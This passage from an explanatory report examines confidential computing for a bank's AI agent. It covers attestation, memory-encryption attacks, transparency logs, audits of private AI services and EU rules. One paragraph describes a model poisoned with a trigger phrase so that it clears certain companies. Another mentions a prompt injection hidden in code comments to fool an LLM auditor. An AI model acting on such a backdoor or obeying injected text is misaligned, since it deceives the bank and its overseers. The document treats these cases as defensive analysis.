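A chip maker can *revoke* a stolen attestation key by telling verifiers to reject its certificate. This works only after someone discovers the theft, and a thief who copies a key and removes the probe may leave no sign. Revocation also shuts out the honest customers on that server until they move to another one.

Since TEE.fail, several blockchain services have started to check a machine's location or to accept only listed processors known to be in secure buildings. A key stolen from a server outside those buildings is then useless. A key stolen from a listed processor would still work, so the protection depends on how well the building is guarded. The bank could put its own server in a locked cage, but it would then have to trust its own technicians instead of the cloud company's.

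Better memory encryption would deal with the physical attacks more directly. A processor can store an authentication tag with each block of data, so that nobody can alter the block undetected. But this provides integrity without freshness. If a write disappears along with its tag, the old data and the old tag still match. The tag also has to cover a counter,

tag = MAC(k, a, counter, P)

and the processor has to protect the counters themselves from replay, for example with a tree of hashes whose root never leaves the chip. Including the counter in the encryption as well would stop equal values from producing equal ciphertexts. All this takes up memory and adds work to each access, which is why the designers of server chips left it out. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors, so the bank would have to wait for new ones.

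The bank could also run one copy of the agent on AMD hardware and another on Intel, and have the payments system release money only when it receives the same transfer request from both. Someone who exploited Mior would control only one copy. If each vendor's chips had an exploitable flaw 10% of the time, and the flaws were unrelated, both would be vulnerable 1% of the time. But TEE.fail and DDRop work against both vendors because their encryption has the same weaknesses, so the two machines would have to be in different buildings under different operators. Even then, the arrangement would protect the bank's money better than its case files, because each copy holds those files and an attacker would need to break into only one to read them.

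## Who checks the attestation

Even when the chip is sound and the report is genuine, attestation gives the bank only a hash. The bank's key server releases the payments credential when M matches a value on an approved list, so someone has to decide which values to approve. If the company that built the compliance agent only emails the bank a hash, the bank no longer has to trust the cloud provider's administrators, but it has to trust that company completely.

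### From a hash to code that someone has read

To accept M for a good reason, the bank needs a chain of equalities and a judgment at the end of it:

M(running) = M(published) = H(Build(source)), where the source is acceptable

The verifier compares the measurement of the running code, which comes from the attestation, with the expected measurement, which comes from a public log. A reproducible build links the expected measurement to the source code, and an audit helps the verifier judge whether to trust that code.

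**Reproducible builds.** Compiling the same program twice often gives slightly different files, because build tools record the time, the folder or the order in which they read their inputs. These differences change M, so an outsider who compiles the published source can't tell whether a mismatch comes from a harmless timestamp or a backdoor. Developers can avoid this by fixing the compiler version, the timestamps and every outside component, so that everyone who builds the source gets the same M. Comparing hashes still won't reveal a backdoor that the compiler itself inserts, because every rebuild will contain it.

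A *transparency log* is a public list of released software measurements that can only grow. Its main use is to expose software built to target one victim. A maker can sign a spying version for a single customer, and a phone that accepts anything the maker signs will run it. If the phone instead accepts only software whose measurement is in the log, the maker has to list the spying version where everyone can find it.

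The log hashes its entries in pairs until one root hash covers them all. With four releases, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄,

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To prove that the third release is in the log, the operator sends h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), and the phone recomputes the root. For a log with a million entries, such a proof needs only 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's, which exposes any attempt to delete an old release. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare roots. The operator can also log a bad release, so the log helps only if somebody examines the entries.

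An independent auditor checks whether the code does what its developer promises. The result applies only to the version the auditor read, so the bank needs the log and the reproducible build to know whether that version is the one running.

### Malicious code behind a valid measurement

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features such as message summaries on servers designed so that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, cannot read their contents. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Two of the flaws let an attacker defeat the protection without changing the attested measurement.

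In the first case, the server read a configuration file after the hardware had taken the measurement. The file could set LD_PRELOAD, a variable that makes a Linux program load extra code when it starts. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to load code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have succeeded. Meta now restricts the characters allowed in these settings and rejects dangerous variables.

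The second flaw was that M did not cover the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device with permission to read and write protected memory. Meta wrote a new bootloader that checks the tables, so tampering with them now changes M.

Other mistakes were in the attestation checks. The client accepted the firmware version stated in the attestation report instead of taking it from AMD's signed certificate, so compromised old firmware could pass as new. The bank's own rule on minimum firmware versions needs the same care. The reports also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have replayed its report indefinitely. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones open, giving its reasons.

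Publishing the code does not guarantee that anyone will notice such flaws. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes several cases from November at small companies that sell access to models running in TEEs. NEAR AI used SGLang, a program for serving models, without a password on its administrator routes. One of these routes could run code contained in incoming data. An attacker reached it through a second bug, in NEAR's own proxy, and ran malicious code inside the TEE. The software's measurement was still correct because NEAR had approved the vulnerable software.

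A company called teemoon had been publishing reviews of every NEAR release since July. It had reported the missing password in August, and in September it noted that only the proxy protected those routes. It missed both bugs the attacker used.

Another provider, Venice, offered end-to-end encryption in which the key for encrypting the answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrote the field containing that key on every request, so an insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Volunteers had missed this in four reviews since March, including one by Miller.

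At a third provider, Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller concludes that the TEE, used properly, should have stopped the breach. He knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a component that several of them share. These are small providers, and companies with larger security teams may do better. But the cases show that a bank should infer little from the code being public.

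A poisoned model is harder to catch than a backdoored program, because its weights have no readable source. To reproduce them, an outsider would have to repeat the training, and might still get slightly different numbers because GPUs do not always perform parallel arithmetic in the same order, which changes the rounding. Testing reveals the poisoning only if a test includes the trigger. If someone trained the compliance agent's model to clear any company whose papers contain a certain phrase, the model would pass every test that left the phrase out. A signed record of the training data would help the bank investigate afterwards, but it would not show that the data were clean.

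### Auditing code that stays secret

Many companies will not publish their agent's source code. One possible compromise is to run the audit inside a TEE. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of the evidence, a certificate that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. In an audit, the program is the auditor's software, the input is the secret source code and the output is a verdict.

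1. The developer and the bank agree on an audit program, and both check its measurement.
2. The developer sends the agent's source code, encrypted, to a TEE running that program.
3. The audit program examines the source and compiles it, which gives the agent's measurement, M.
4. The TEE releases only the verdict and M, in a report that the hardware signs.
5. The bank adds M to its approved list if the verdict is good enough.

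The bank never receives the source code. The developer cannot submit clean code for the audit and then run something else, because M would differ.

The certificate does not show that the audit program is good at finding backdoors. A fixed set of rules will miss whatever its writers did not foresee. A language model is more flexible, but it can also miss faults, as Codex did in the AEGIS test, and a dishonest developer could deceive it by hiding a prompt injection in the source code comments. The verdict's level of detail is also a problem. A long list of findings would reveal the code that the developer wants to keep secret, but the bank would learn very little from a bare "pass".

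### Three private AI services

Apple, Google and Meta run services in which the user's device is supposed to check the server before sending it anything. The table draws on Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* and later Apple documents, and on Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). The scope of Google's first audit comes from InfoQ (2025), and the information on WhatsApp comes from *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026).

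| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's own chips; since June 2026 also Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud | Includes Google's own AI chips | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs |
| What checks the server | The user's Apple device | The user's device | The WhatsApp app |
| What outsiders can examine | A log of measurements, the software images and part of the source code | A log of the server software, a technical brief and audit results | The audit report and a log of authorised machines; the images are not yet fully reproducible |
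| Outside review | Open to any researcher, with rewards of up to $1 million | NCC Group reviewed the architecture, a cryptographic library and the relay that hides users' addresses | Trail of Bits, before launch |
| Agent features | Tool use and complex reasoning | Memory across devices, planned | Message summaries and a text-only chat; help inside existing chats, planned |

Apple publishes the most. A device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements appear in the public log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let a researcher run the server software on a Mac and modify it. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update comes out, so devices can trust a release for up to three months before outsiders can inspect it. The log would therefore expose a backdoor after the fact and might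 deter Apple from adding one, but it would not protect the first users. Apple releases the source code of only some components, so researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs.

In all three services, the company being checked also writes the software that does the checking. An altered version of WhatsApp or Apple's operating system could skip the attestation. The bank is better placed because it can write or choose the verifier on its own key server.

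Only Apple's service already covers an agent's planning. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, the service's most demanding tasks, including tool use by agents, run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. Apple keeps its own log of the hardware there. For components that could leak user data, it requires evidence from at least two independent vendors, so a single stolen attestation key should not be enough to pass a phone's checks. Apple said when it announced the expansion that the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

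The new Siri can search mail and messages, act across apps and continue conversations on other devices, according to Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech*. Private Cloud Compute protects only the agent's planning. It keeps nothing after it replies, so the agent's memory must be stored elsewhere, and the service's guarantees do not cover what an app does with a request.

In September, Google announced a plan to add memory to its service, which until now has erased everything when a task ended. Each user's history would sit in an encrypted database whose keys stay on the user's devices, and a TEE would decrypt it briefly for each request. Help Net Security notes that Google presents the uses of this memory as possibilities, not current features. An administrator who stole a copy of the database could not read it without the keys, but encryption alone would not prevent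 a rollback to an older copy.

Meta's Private Processing handles single exchanges with a model, but Meta's agent, Muse, does not yet run on it. *Risky* (2026) quotes a journalist's report that Muse will soon get an encrypted mode that hides the user's activity from Meta, and objects that outsiders cannot tell whether such a mode contains a backdoor. Meta could answer that objection with a public log and a reproducible build. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was also testing private inference.

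### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argues that TEEs do not reconcile AI with secure messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write that end-to-end encryption gives users mathematical grounds for believing that the messaging company cannot read their conversations. They are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the phone. But when a feature needs a larger computer, the text goes to a company's server, and the user has to rely on a TEE.

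*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which introduces an earlier article for the American Civil Liberties Union, calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself. The attacks on memory modules support this. Meta controls the buildings that house its servers, and AMD excludes physical attacks from its threat model. Trail of Bits found that Meta therefore needed extra controls on which processors the system could trust.

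Someone who wants a summary that the phone cannot produce would otherwise send the messages to an ordinary server, where the company can read them. Schneier explains that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. To read the messages, Meta would have to defeat protections built by AMD and NVIDIA, or release dishonest software that its public records might expose. On an ordinary server, a promise not to look would create neither obstacle. A court order can also override such a promise, and a company that never holds readable chats has much less to hand over. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its users' ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews.

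This reply works better for some services than others. Apple designs both the chips and the software in its own data centres, so it holds both roles there. Its arrangement with Google, Intel and NVIDIA separates the roles more clearly, although it puts the data in another company's data centre.

Running an agent on the user's own device does not solve the problem either. Shivam reports in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* that in November 2026, tests by Reuters, Signal and the AI Now Institute found that Muse could read Signal messages on Android phones and Macs. It used notifications and screenshots, with permissions that users had granted during set-up, without needing to break Signal's encryption.

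The reply is convincing when someone sends only their own text to an AI service, but much weaker for a group chat, because the other members agreed to end-to-end encryption and may never have agreed to a TEE. EFF wants AI built into a device to have no access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in, but one member's consent would expose everyone else's messages. The consent part of the objection would stand even if the hardware were perfect.

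### What European law requires

A bank in the European Union also has to satisfy its regulators. Forough and colleagues list alignment with two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), as one of six open problems. Of the two, only DORA explicitly requires financial companies to protect data in use, and neither requires a trusted execution environment (TEE).

Article 9 of DORA requires financial companies to maintain high standards of confidentiality and integrity for data at rest, in use and in transit. Under Article 6 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which contains the detailed rules, a company must have an encryption policy based on its own data classification and risk assessment. The policy must cover encryption of data in use "where necessary". If such encryption is not possible, the company must process the data in a separated and protected environment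 or take equivalent measures.

A TEE fits this description well, but so might an isolated server in the bank's own building. The bank would have to justify its choice in its risk assessment, and would find it hard to argue that no protection was necessary if an agent read case files on a rented machine.

The AI Act is less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behavior and, where appropriate, include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not mention data in use. It may also not apply to an agent that screens payments for money laundering, because the Act may not class such an agent as high-risk. Where the article does apply, its provisions on poisoned models require evidence that a hardware measurement cannot supply.

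Adoption surveys such as IDC's do not indicate what a regulator will accept, because they record what IT leaders report about their own companies.
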